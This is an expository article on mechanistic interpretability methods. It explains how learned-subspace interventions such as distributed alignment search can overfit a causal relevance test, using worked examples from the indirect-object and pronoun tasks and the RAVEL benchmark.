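# Learned subspace interventions and the risk of overfitting a test of constitutive relevance

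## The relevance test and the search for a part that passes it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside artificial neural networks. Researchers try to identify which internal parts of a network produce a given behavior and what each part does. The parts they propose may be single artificial neurons, larger units of the architecture, or subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of a network's internal states. Finding a subspace usually takes a search. To show that a subspace matters, a researcher changes its value and observes the output. But some searches look for the subspace whose change has the desired effect on the output. That subspace then passes the test because the search selected it for passing, so it is hard to say how strongly this result supports the claim that the subspace matters.

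### Mutual manipulability

The reasoning behind the test comes from the philosophy of neuroscience. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, take a mechanism to be a collection of things that act and interact in an organized way and so bring about some phenomenon. An animal's body contains a great deal that has nothing to do with any particular behavior, so a scientist needs some way to sort the parts that belong to the mechanism from the rest. Constitutive relevance is the relation a component has to a phenomenon when it is part of the mechanism responsible for it. In 2007 the philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test for it, mutual manipulability. To establish that a component is relevant to what a system does, it is enough to show three things:

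1. the component is part of the system;
2. some change to the component's activity changes the system's behavior;
3. some change to the system's behavior changes the component's activity.

Craver and colleagues illustrate the test with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. One candidate part of the mechanism is a sensory neuron called ALML. In a bottom-up experiment, the scientist intervenes on the neuron and watches the worm. She can silence the neuron and tap the head to see whether the worm still retreats, or feed current into the neuron without tapping the head to see whether the worm retreats anyway. In a top-down experiment, she taps the head and records from the neuron while the worm backs up. A neuron that passes lies on the causal path from tap to retreat, and Craver and colleagues hold that this "causal betweenness" makes it part of the mechanism.

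The test needs both directions. With recording alone, a neuron that fires at every touch but has no effect on behavior would pass, while with stimulation alone, so would a neuron that could make the worm reverse but stays silent whenever its head is touched.

Craver and colleagues add a matching condition, which requires the neuron to be doing the same thing in both kinds of experiment. Suppose a tap makes the neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and the experimenter then drives it with a steady train of 80 spikes per second. Both count loosely as "activation", but they are different activities, so the second experiment doesn't bear on the first. Or suppose she stimulates the neuron so hard that it dies, which a brush with a hair would never do. An experimenter who forces a part into a state it never reaches in ordinary operation learns what the part can do, which may be quite different from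 what it ordinarily does.

Mutual manipulability is a sufficient but not necessary condition for constitutive relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that Craver himself discussed parts that seem relevant but fail the test. If neither manipulation has an effect, Craver counts the part as irrelevant; if only one does, the question stays open. Philosophers have also disputed whether anyone can coherently intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, which is why Craver and colleagues now describe each experiment as a causal test on the process from input to output.

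### The parts of a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and each neuron holds one of them. A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes the activations from the previous stage and produces new ones.

Most current language models are transformers. Interpretability experiments often use a small one, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, from 2019. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token position, it keeps a list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Each of its 12 layers reads from this list and adds its results back, so earlier layers affect later ones through the residual stream.

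Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each of the layer's 12 attention heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions in the text and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. The MLP layer processes each position separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a nonlinear function to each, and projecting the result back down to 768. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities of coming next.

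A site is a place in the network where a researcher intervenes, such as the residual stream after layer 8 at the last token. The state at a site is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Each neuron is an axis of that space, while a direction can mix many neurons in fixed proportions. A researcher can go through the neurons of a layer one at a time, but finding directions that do not line up with neurons requires a tool from outside the network, such as a trained classifier or an autoencoder (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*).

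### Interchange interventions

The standard experiment on such parts is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, causal tracing or resample ablation (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with landmarks. The researcher runs the network on a source input, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations at the chosen site. She then runs it on a base input, "The Colosseum is in", and replaces the activations at that site with the stored ones. If the network now continues with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site carries something that the answer depends on.

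This operation covers both halves of Craver's test. The source and base inputs produce different values at the site, so changing what the network is doing changes the part. The copied value then changes the output, so the part also affects what the network does. When the researcher copies the whole state, something like the matching condition holds too, because a real input produced every value she copies.

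She can also copy only part of the state. For a single direction, given by a vector $v$ of length 1, the new state is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}})\, v .$$

The dot products measure how far each state extends along $v$. The formula replaces the base's value with the source's and leaves everything orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. Matching is now less certain, because the new state combines part of one state with the rest of another, and there may be no input to the network that would produce that combination.

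### Scoring a hypothesis

Finding only that the output changed is a weak result. A sharper test predicts how it should change. To make that prediction, researchers write down a high-level causal model, a small algorithm with named variables that they suspect the network carries out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) uses a puzzle in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

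In one example, the base input is two pentagons, then a triangle and a square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is false. The source input is a square and a pentagon, then two triangles, and its answer is also false. The intervention gives the base run the source's value for "the second pair matches". Both variables are now true, so the algorithm returns true, an answer that neither input gives by itself. If the network holds that variable at some site, copying the site's state from the source run into the base run should make the network answer true as well.

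Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the high-level model predicts. In the shapes puzzle, each of four slots holds one of three shapes, which gives 81 inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons handle the first pair of shapes and four others the second, and its IIA is 100 percent. A lower score is harder to interpret, because an intervention with no effect still agrees with the prediction whenever base and source share the variable's value. They share it in 3,645 of the 6,561 pairs, so an intervention that does nothing scores 56 percent.

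The result of this procedure depends on where the researcher looks for the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer true only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers true if the neurons add up to more than 1.8, which is correct for every input pair. On the source (1, 1) the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, and on the base (0, 1) they hold −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron stores the first input. Copying that neuron's value from source to base should then make the network answer true, but the neurons add up to only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it answers false.

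The hypothesis about the algorithm was correct, but it was tested on the wrong part. Along the direction (0.94, 0.34), the base has the value 0 and the source has the value 1, which are exactly their first inputs. Swapping the value along that direction gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the answer is true. There is good reason to search among directions, because a trained network need not keep one variable per neuron, and a researcher who tests only neurons will sometimes reject a correct account.

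### The Mary and John task

Much of the evidence on learned subspaces comes from one language task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, John, is named twice, so a simple algorithm can solve the task by collecting the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

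Wang and colleagues scored the network by its logit difference, the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the network gave the indirect object the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so a difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John.

Wang and colleagues traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The signal mainly encodes the position, first or second, of the name that later heads should not attend to. Heads in layers 9 to 11, which they call name movers, read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

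This position is the variable that matters for subspace research. Makelov and colleagues write ABB for sentences in which the indirect object comes first (Mary and John, then John) and BAB for those in which it comes second (John and Mary, then John). They pair sentences that differ only in this order, so the correct answer is Mary in both. Copying only the position signal from an ABB source into a BAB base steers the name movers to the first name, which is John in the base sentence, so the network should answer John instead of Mary.

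Makelov and colleagues measure such a swap in two ways. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network predicts the repeated name, which is IIA for this hypothesis. The fractional logit difference decrease is 1 minus the ratio of the logit difference after the swap to the one before. It is 0 if nothing changes, 100 percent if the two names end up with equal logits, and higher if John's logit ends up above Mary's. A swap that cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.75 scores 50 percent on the logit measure but zero on accuracy, because Mary's logit is still higher. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three contributions of that size would flip the answer. It is also more lenient, so a reader should want to see both.

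### A part that the search chose for passing

The neuroscientist who tests the cell ALML has chosen it on anatomical grounds before she begins, and it could easily have failed the test. Wang and colleagues were in a slightly weaker position, since they searched through the attention heads and kept those with large effects. But GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, its architecture fixes what they are, and the effect on the output was not the only evidence. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the heads they had identified as name movers copy names, a property they had not used to select them. On single name tokens, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

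Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger, Wu and colleagues, adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until interchange interventions on it give the outputs that the high-level model predicts. The candidates are every direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, rather than 144 heads, and DAS selects among them by their success in the test itself. Makelov and colleagues ask whether the success of patching with whole components carries over to subspaces found this way.

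Suppose a real part of the mechanism passes a test 90 percent of the time and an arbitrary candidate passes 5 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the candidate is real by 18. If the search is flexible enough to find a passing candidate 80 percent of the time even where there is no real part, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. This doesn't count against the subspace itself, because a good search should find the real part where one exists. But the score alone is not enough to show that the subspace is real. Readers also need to know how often the search would find a passing candidate where there is no real part.

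A search can mislead in two ways, which call for different remedies. The familiar one is overfitting the sample, where a subspace's success depends on the particular training examples and disappears on new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by holding data back. In DAS, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it, they freeze the network's parameters, train the alignment on one set of interventions and measure IIA on another.

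A subspace can overfit the test even when its success carries over to new examples. This happens when the success comes from optimizing the intervention rather than from the network's own use of the subspace. Suppose a man wants to know how a family gets into its house, and he files a blank key until it turns the lock on the back door. The key keeps working, but this doesn't show that anyone in the family uses that door, which may have stood locked for years. Freezing the network doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting, because the optimization shapes the intervention, just as the man could make his key without altering the lock.

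A researcher who wants to know which of these she has can start by training the subspace and measuring its IIA on new data. She then runs controls, repeating the search where there is nothing real to find, for instance on arbitrary labels or an untrained network. Next she looks for dormant pathways, which are routes to the output that are inactive on natural inputs but that an intervention can activate. She also compares the effect of copying the learned part with that of copying the whole state at the same site, since *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that the learned part often changes the output more. After that she checks whether the network reached its new answer by its usual route. She states a claim only after these checks, and it should be no stronger than the evidence supports. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that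 an intervention can establish that a component affects a behavior while several accounts of what the component does remain possible.

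## How a subspace is trained to pass the test

Distributed alignment search starts from a hypothesized algorithm and one of its variables. The researcher collects pairs of base and source inputs and labels each pair with the answer the algorithm gives on the base input when the variable is set to its value from the source input. She can produce thousands of these labels without running the network.

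Next she picks a site with $d$ dimensions and a size $k$ for the subspace, and freezes the network's weights. That leaves only a matrix $P$ to train. It has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and the columns are orthonormal: each is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. For every pair, the swap combines the base's state $h_b$ with the source's state $h_s$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + PP^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

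Here $P^{\top}$ measures the difference between the two states along the $k$ directions, and $P$ turns those $k$ measurements back into a change of the full state. This is the single-direction swap when $k = 1$ and whole-state patching when $k = d$. Whole-state patching copies the entire state, so there is no subspace to train.

The network finishes its computation from the new state, and gradient descent adjusts $P$ to bring the output closer to the label. Training minimizes a smooth loss, most often cross-entropy, because gradient descent can't optimize IIA directly. IIA counts right and wrong answers, and a tiny change in $P$ usually changes none of them. The researcher computes IIA only after $P$ is fixed. The columns of $P$ must stay orthonormal during training. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), the optimizer changes an unconstrained matrix, and QR decomposition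 turns it into one with orthonormal columns before each swap.

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS, describe the same operation as a rotation. Their alignment map rotates the state so that a few coordinates stand for the variable. They then swap those coordinates and rotate the state back.

### A patch by hand

The two-neuron network from the previous section is small enough to check on paper. For inputs $p$ and $q$, its neurons hold $0.94p - 0.34q$ and $0.34p + 0.94q$, and it outputs true if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose the variable is the first input, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). The network outputs false for both the base and the source. The label is true, because the first input comes from the source and the second from the base, and both are 1.

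The base state is (−0.34, 0.94), the source state is (0.94, 0.34), and the source minus the base is (1.28, −0.60). Suppose $P$ is the single column (0.94, 0.34), a direction 20 degrees from the first neuron's axis. The difference has a component of 0.94 × 1.28 − 0.34 × 0.60 = 1.00 along this direction. Adding 1.00 times the direction to the base state gives (0.60, 1.28). These entries sum to 1.88, so the network answers true.

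With two neurons and one direction, the search adjusts only the angle. The table gives the sum of the two neurons after a swap at each of four angles. The base is always (0, 1), and the label is true for both sources.

| Angle of the direction | Source (1, 1) | Source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (the first neuron) | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 20° | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 32.5° | 1.95 | 1.65 |
| 45° | 1.88 | 1.28 |

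Patching neuron by neuron fails here because each neuron mixes the two inputs. Copying the first neuron brings over most of the source's first input, but also part of its second. Copying the second neuron does the reverse, and copying both replaces the second input entirely. No set of whole neurons gives the right answer for both pairs, which is the reason to learn a rotation.

The table also shows how much the learned direction depends on the training pairs. If the researcher trained only on the source (1, 1), with a loss that favors a higher sum, training would settle at 32.5 degrees, halfway between the direction in which the two states differ (20 degrees) and the direction to which the output responds most strongly (45 degrees). This swap would pass on its training pair but fail on the other source. To find the direction that stores the first input, she needs pairs in which the second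 input differs too.

### The first experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on hierarchical equality, the task from the shapes puzzle, in which the network must decide whether two pairs of objects either both match or both don't. They used random vectors as objects and trained a three-layer network that solved the task perfectly, even for vectors that weren't in its training data. They then tested three hypotheses about what the network computes on the way to its answer: whether each pair matches, whether the left pair matches, or just which object comes first. They trained a rotation for each hypothesis at each layer.

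These are the IIAs for a network with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, next to the best result of a brute-force search over groups of neurons:

| Hypothesis | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs' equality | DAS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Neuron groups | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Left pair's equality | DAS | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| | Neuron groups | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
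| Identity of first object | DAS | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| | Neuron groups | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Chance is about 0.50, so only the two equality hypotheses have real support, and only in the first layer. The network may already have combined the two comparisons by the second layer. The perfect score needs qualifying because two variables of eight dimensions each fill a 16-neuron layer, so the search only had to find a way to divide the layer between them. With one dimension per variable, the score was still 0.88. Geiger and colleagues computed all these scores on the training data and kept the best of three random starts.

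A second rotation, trained to find the identity of the first object within the subspace for the left pair's equality, scored 0.51. The subspace seems to hold the result of the comparison but not the objects compared.

The same check gave a different result in their second experiment. They trained BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions per token, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their hypothesis had one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. At layer 9, with 256 dimensions per variable, IIA was 1.00. But a second rotation within the entailment subspace recovered the identity of the first word with an IIA of 0.98. Geiger and colleagues concluded that, despite the perfect IIA, the subspace stored the two words rather than the relation between them.

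### Learning the size as well

In ordinary DAS the researcher has to choose $k$, and for a state with thousands of dimensions she can't try every value. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, proposed Boundless DAS, which learns the size along with the rotation. After rotating the state, it gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source's value to copy. Leaving out a factor that matters only at the lower edge, the weight of coordinate $i$ is

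$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $b$ is a trainable boundary and $\beta$ is a temperature. With the boundary at 300 and a temperature of 50, coordinate 250 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 350 a weight of 0.27. Moving the boundary slightly changes these weights slightly, so gradient descent can adjust it. The temperature falls during training. By the time it reaches 0.1, the two weights are 1 and 0 for all practical purposes. Before measuring IIA, Wu and colleagues round every weight to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary subspace.

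They applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 dimensions per token. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an amount, such as 3.50 dollars, lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55. Alpaca was right 85 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| Variable in the hypothesis | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
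|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Two variables, one check for each bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the two bounds | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of bounds as a unit | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

They searched seven of the 32 layers at every token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt, ran three random seeds each time, and reported the best seed. The boundary checks scored much higher than the alternatives, especially after accounting for the random rotations. In successful runs each variable took up 5 to 10 percent of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions.

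The top score of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that swaps sometimes put the network in a better state than it had reached on its own. This is possible, but a search that rewards correct outputs could also produce such a result without involving the mechanism under study.

Learned sizes vary widely between studies. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) applies Boundless DAS to the Mary and John task. The subspace for the position of the name took up 15 percent of the available dimensions in layer 8. The subspace for the correct name took up 47 percent in layer 9, while a run of ordinary DAS at the same place used a fixed size of 20 dimensions. The size Boundless DAS learns is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions the network needs for a variable.

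### Choices open to the searcher

Gradient descent does only part of the searching. The researcher also chooses, and can revise:

- the hypothesis, and the variable within it;
- the base and source pairs;
- the site, meaning the kind of component, the layer and the token position;
- the dimension $k$, or the rule for learning it;
- the starting subspace and the random seed;
- the loss, and the moment at which training stops.

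Published studies answer these questions differently. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) fixes $k$ at 1 and trains a separate direction for every layer and every position in its sentence templates. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a study of arithmetic, compares sizes of 16, 22 and 32. It starts each search from a random subspace inside the span of the leading principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* chooses among saved versions of the subspace by their scores on a held-out part of the training data.

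Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, trained between 52 and 96 subspaces for each combination of network and variable, 1,188 in all. They sensibly report the average over layers as well as the best layer. If a researcher trains 96 subspaces where there is nothing to find, and tests each on 100 pairs with an even chance of success on every pair, the scores will average about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the scores are independent, the best will typically be about 62 percent. *Beyond the Readout* guards against such chance results by keeping up to 512 pairs for validation and another 512 for the final test.

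### Counting parameters

Within a single run, the freedom of the search has a definite size. The matrix $P$ contains $dk$ numbers, but many matrices describe the same subspace. As *Deep Learning for Subspace Regression* (2025) explains, multiplying such a matrix on the right by any invertible $k \times k$ matrix leaves the subspace unchanged. That removes $k^2$ degrees of freedom, so a subspace has

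$$dk - k^2 = k(d - k)$$

free parameters. One direction in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small has 767. A subspace of 2,137 dimensions out of 4,096 has 2,137 × 1,959, or about 4.19 million. This is close to the maximum, since the count peaks when the subspace fills half the space. It falls to zero for whole-state patching.

The subspace with 4.19 million parameters comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in addition problems, with only 1,024 training pairs. The swap produced the predicted answer for just 3.1 percent of the 256 pairs used to choose among three seeds, and for one of the 64 held-out pairs, so the subspace did not pass the test on new pairs. Having thousands of parameters per training pair makes overfitting seem almost inevitable, but one would have to compare these scores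 with the score on the training pairs to tell whether the search had overfitted or had never found anything.

The search may be less powerful than its parameter count suggests. The network's weights stay fixed, and a swap can only add a projection of the difference between two states that the network computed. Many of the parameters may have little or no effect, because they turn the subspace toward directions along which the two states hardly differ and to which the output hardly responds.

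A subspace with few dimensions can still have many free parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a size penalty to Boundless DAS and reaches an IIA of 1.0 in one small network with about 29 of 512 dimensions, which still leaves about 14,000 free parameters. Training can go wrong with even one parameter. In the two-neuron network, the angle was the only adjustable parameter, and training on the wrong pair would still have moved it away from the direction that stored the first input.

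### What the loss rewards

DAS usually minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the label. Some studies instead maximize a logit difference, the label's logit minus the logit of the base's original answer. A third option is to minimize the squared distance between the change in the output and a chosen target.

Suppose there are only two possible answers. On the base input the log odds of the source's answer are −3, and on the source input they are +3, so replacing the whole input changes them by 6. Here are the scores the three losses give to swaps that change the log odds by 3, 6 and 9 (lower is better).

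| Change in log odds | Probability of the label | Cross-entropy | Negative logit difference | Squared error, target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 9 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.002 | −6 | 9 |

The logit difference improves by the same amount with every further unit of change, however far the swap has already gone. Cross-entropy also keeps improving as the change grows, but the gains shrink as the label becomes nearly certain. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that when there are many possible answers, cross-entropy rewards lowering the logit of the base's answer only in proportion to that answer's probability, so lowering it further gains little once the answer is improbable. Squared error penalizes a swap that goes 3 units too far as much as one that stops 3 units short.

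This matters because the first two losses keep pushing the subspace toward a larger effect even after the output agrees with the hypothesis. A squared error stops doing so once the output matches its target, which is what the network itself produces. *Whose Effect Is It?* finds that this change alone removes most of the excess effect of learned subspaces over whole-state patching. But matching the target doesn't identify the right subspace. In the two-neuron network with the source (1, 1), the directions at 20 and 45 degrees both raise the sum by 1.28, exactly as much as copying the whole state, but only the 20-degree direction stores the variable.

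### Pronouns: three hypotheses in one network

A current application is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, June 2026), which examines texts that introduce a technician as "they", mention a customer as "she", and then return to the technician with a blank to fill. A network could fill the blank with "they" by retrieving the technician's pronoun, with "she" by repeating the latest pronoun, or with "he" by relying on a stereotype. Trinley and colleagues call these group binding, recency and stereotype.

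The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each hypothesis at every second layer of six language models, using cross-entropy loss and lowering the temperature from 50 to 0.1. For each hypothesis, they kept the layer with the highest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on the evaluation data. They then trained again on three datasets of 14,400 examples, each built to isolate one of the hypotheses, with an 80/20 split between training and evaluation.

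In the layer search on Gemma-2-9B, group binding and recency both reached an IIA of 1.00, and stereotype reached 0.90. Trinley and colleagues take this to mean that all three mechanisms are present, but it could also mean that the search is good at finding a subspace for whichever hypothesis it is given. In Qwen2.5-7B, on the dataset meant to isolate group binding, group binding scored 0.93, recency 0.95 and stereotype 1.00, so IIA alone did little to distinguish the three hypotheses.

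In a more informative transfer test, Trinley and colleagues froze each trained rotation and tried it on the datasets for the other hypotheses. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency data, 0.12 on the group-binding data and 0.00 on the stereotype data, as expected of a subspace specific to recency. The rotations for group binding and stereotype tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, and Trinley and colleagues treat them as overlapping.

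They also combined the three mechanisms into a model of the network's pronoun probabilities, this time with whole-state patches and no trained rotation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the combined model scored 0.958 for Gemma-2-9B with group binding and 0.957 without it. DAS had found a subspace with a perfect IIA for group binding, even though that mechanism added almost nothing to the accuracy of the combined model.

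### Training without an algorithm

Muratore and Mathis (November 2026) change where the labels come from. They observe that IIA depends on the hypothesized algorithm only through the answers it gives. In their method, the researcher replaces the algorithm with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change the network's answer.

In one of their tasks, a question about the color of coconuts offers four options labeled X, C, P and A, and the second is correct. The variable is the position of the correct option. If the source is a question whose fourth option is correct, the swap should make the network answer A. The researcher specifies the four labels and the rule that the source's position replaces the base's. She doesn't have to specify how the network finds the answer or which answer is right.

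The numbers in the target come from the frozen network. Suppose it gives C, the label in the second position, a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the others. When this question is the source, those four shares are the target for the base. Muratore and Mathis split the cross-entropy loss into one part that compares the shares with the target and another that rewards keeping probability on the listed answers. For most tasks they use only the first part. It is lowest when the shares match the target exactly, so making the network more certain than it was on the source doesn't reduce the loss further.

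With the same training budget, the method does about as well as DAS. On the option-position task in the language model Gemma-2-2B, it scored 90.2 percent and DAS scored 91.7. Shuffling which bases were paired with which sources lowered the score by only 0.07 to 1.3 points. Drawing sources from a smaller pool of prompts lowered it by 5.6 points.

The choice of target made a clearer difference on science questions that the network sometimes gets wrong. In 111 test pairs where the network answered the source question incorrectly, a subspace trained on the network's own probabilities transferred the network's answer 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Muratore and Mathis argue that a correct answer describes the task, whereas a swap is meant to carry over the network's state, including its mistakes.

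To apply the method to the carry in addition, the researcher must solve the problem herself so that she can list the sum with the carry and the sum without it. The Mary and John task still required numbers from a hypothesized model. On that task, at the attention heads that carry the position of the repeated name, the new method reached an IIA of 80.1 percent and DAS reached 79.0 percent. Copying those heads' whole output reached 77.2 percent, and a random subspace reached 40.5 percent. Removing the algorithm also doesn't solve the selection problem, because training still keeps whatever subspace changes the output as requested. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that such a subspace need not be unique and may act through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

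## Testing on data and tasks kept out of training

Researchers usually guard against overfitting the sample by testing the frozen subspace on examples that were not used to find it. A pass is stronger evidence the more those examples differ from the training pairs.

### How different the test should be

Suppose a researcher has trained a direction to carry the position signal in the Mary and John task. She could test it on any of these:

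| What is new | Example | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs | More sentences of the same kind, with familiar names and wording | The direction does not depend on particular training pairs |
| The names | Sentences about Alice and Tom, who never appear in training | The direction carries position, whoever the names belong to |
| The template | "Then, Mary and John were working at the school" in place of "went to the store" | The direction does not depend on one wording |
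| The context | Ordinary web text in which a name is about to recur | The network uses the direction outside the researcher's own sentences |
| The task | A different task that also requires the position of a repeated name | The network reuses one variable for both tasks |

The claims in the table get broader from top to bottom, so a failure in a lower row does not refute the narrower claims above it. For example, if the direction works for new names but not in a new template, the network may keep the signal at a different token position in that template.

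Even the narrowest of these tests is easy to get wrong. The shapes puzzle has 81 inputs, which make 6,561 pairs. A random half of those pairs will almost certainly contain every input, so the held-out pairs only recombine states that the search has already used. Dividing the inputs before pairing them is safer.

Makelov and colleagues set a fairly demanding test for their position directions. They divided 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places evenly between training and test data, trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third. They also searched web text for passages where the network's states extended unusually far along one of their directions, then examined where the name movers attended in those passages.

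### Choices need their own data

The researcher usually picks the site, the dimension and the random seed by comparing scores, so the best subspace's score on the pairs used for that comparison is too high on average. In the earlier example of 96 subspaces with nothing to find, the best subspace scored 62 percent but would score about 50 percent on new pairs.

The researcher therefore needs one set for training, another for tuning these choices, and a third that she scores only after every choice is final, including the hypothesis. If she changes the algorithm after seeing the test scores and tests again on the same set, that set has become a tuning set.

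### Training on two names

A single direction has 767 free parameters in the residual stream and 3,071 in an MLP layer, so one might expect DAS to overfit a small sample anywhere in the network. Makelov and colleagues expected this too. They built a dataset with only two names and one fixed template. If the place and the object also stay the same, two names can make only four sentences, so each layer has only four different states at the last token, far fewer than the direction's free parameters.

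They trained one direction per layer on this dataset, in the residual stream and separately in the MLP layers, and repeated the procedure on the full dataset for comparison. They then measured the fractional logit difference decrease on the kind of data used for training and on test data with all names and templates.

The directions trained on two names overfit, since their effect was significantly larger on the training data than on the test data. But overfitting did not produce working directions in every layer. The effect was largest in layer 8, which lies between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it, and was also high in neighboring layers. In some other layers the effect was above zero, but it was small and not high compared with that of directions trained on the full data.

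So a tiny sample inflated the score where a general solution existed but did not create a solution elsewhere, probably because a swap can only copy an existing difference between states. Before the heads in layers 7 and 8 have written the position signal, the last token's states for the two name orders probably differ very little, so a swap along any direction can have little effect.

This result is reassuring about small samples, but it comes from one task in a small network, with one-dimensional subspaces. A subspace of several hundred dimensions has many more parameters that can be fitted to its training pairs.

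### New entities and new contexts

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that separates two kinds of novelty. Its entities are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, and each entity has several attributes. A city, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a latitude, a longitude and a time zone. The task is to find a subspace that holds one attribute and none of the others.

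In a typical test, the base input to the language model Llama2-7B is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source is a sentence about Tokyo. The swap takes place in the residual stream at the last token of the city's name. If the subspace holds the continent, the model should answer "Asia". The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the answer in this way, which is IIA for the target attribute.

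The benchmark has two settings. In the Entity setting, half of the entities are for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for testing, with the same prompt templates throughout. The Context setting divides the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. These are the Cause scores for DAS, in percent:

| Entity type | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 73.0 | 75.3 |
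| Nobel laureates | 36.6 | 50.7 |
| Verbs | 52.3 | 67.1 |
| Physical objects | 38.1 | 65.4 |
| Occupations | 38.7 | 59.0 |

New entities are harder in every row. Part of the gap may come from the choice of dimension, which could differ between the settings. A gap is also expected because, when the same entities appear in training and testing, a method can succeed by learning facts about each one separately.

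Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute of a laureate from the network's state. In new contexts, the classifiers were at least 99 percent accurate on every attribute. On laureates absent from the training data, their accuracy was 8 percent for the year of the award and 1 percent for the year of birth. A classifier that scores almost perfectly in new contexts may therefore have memorized the people in its training data.

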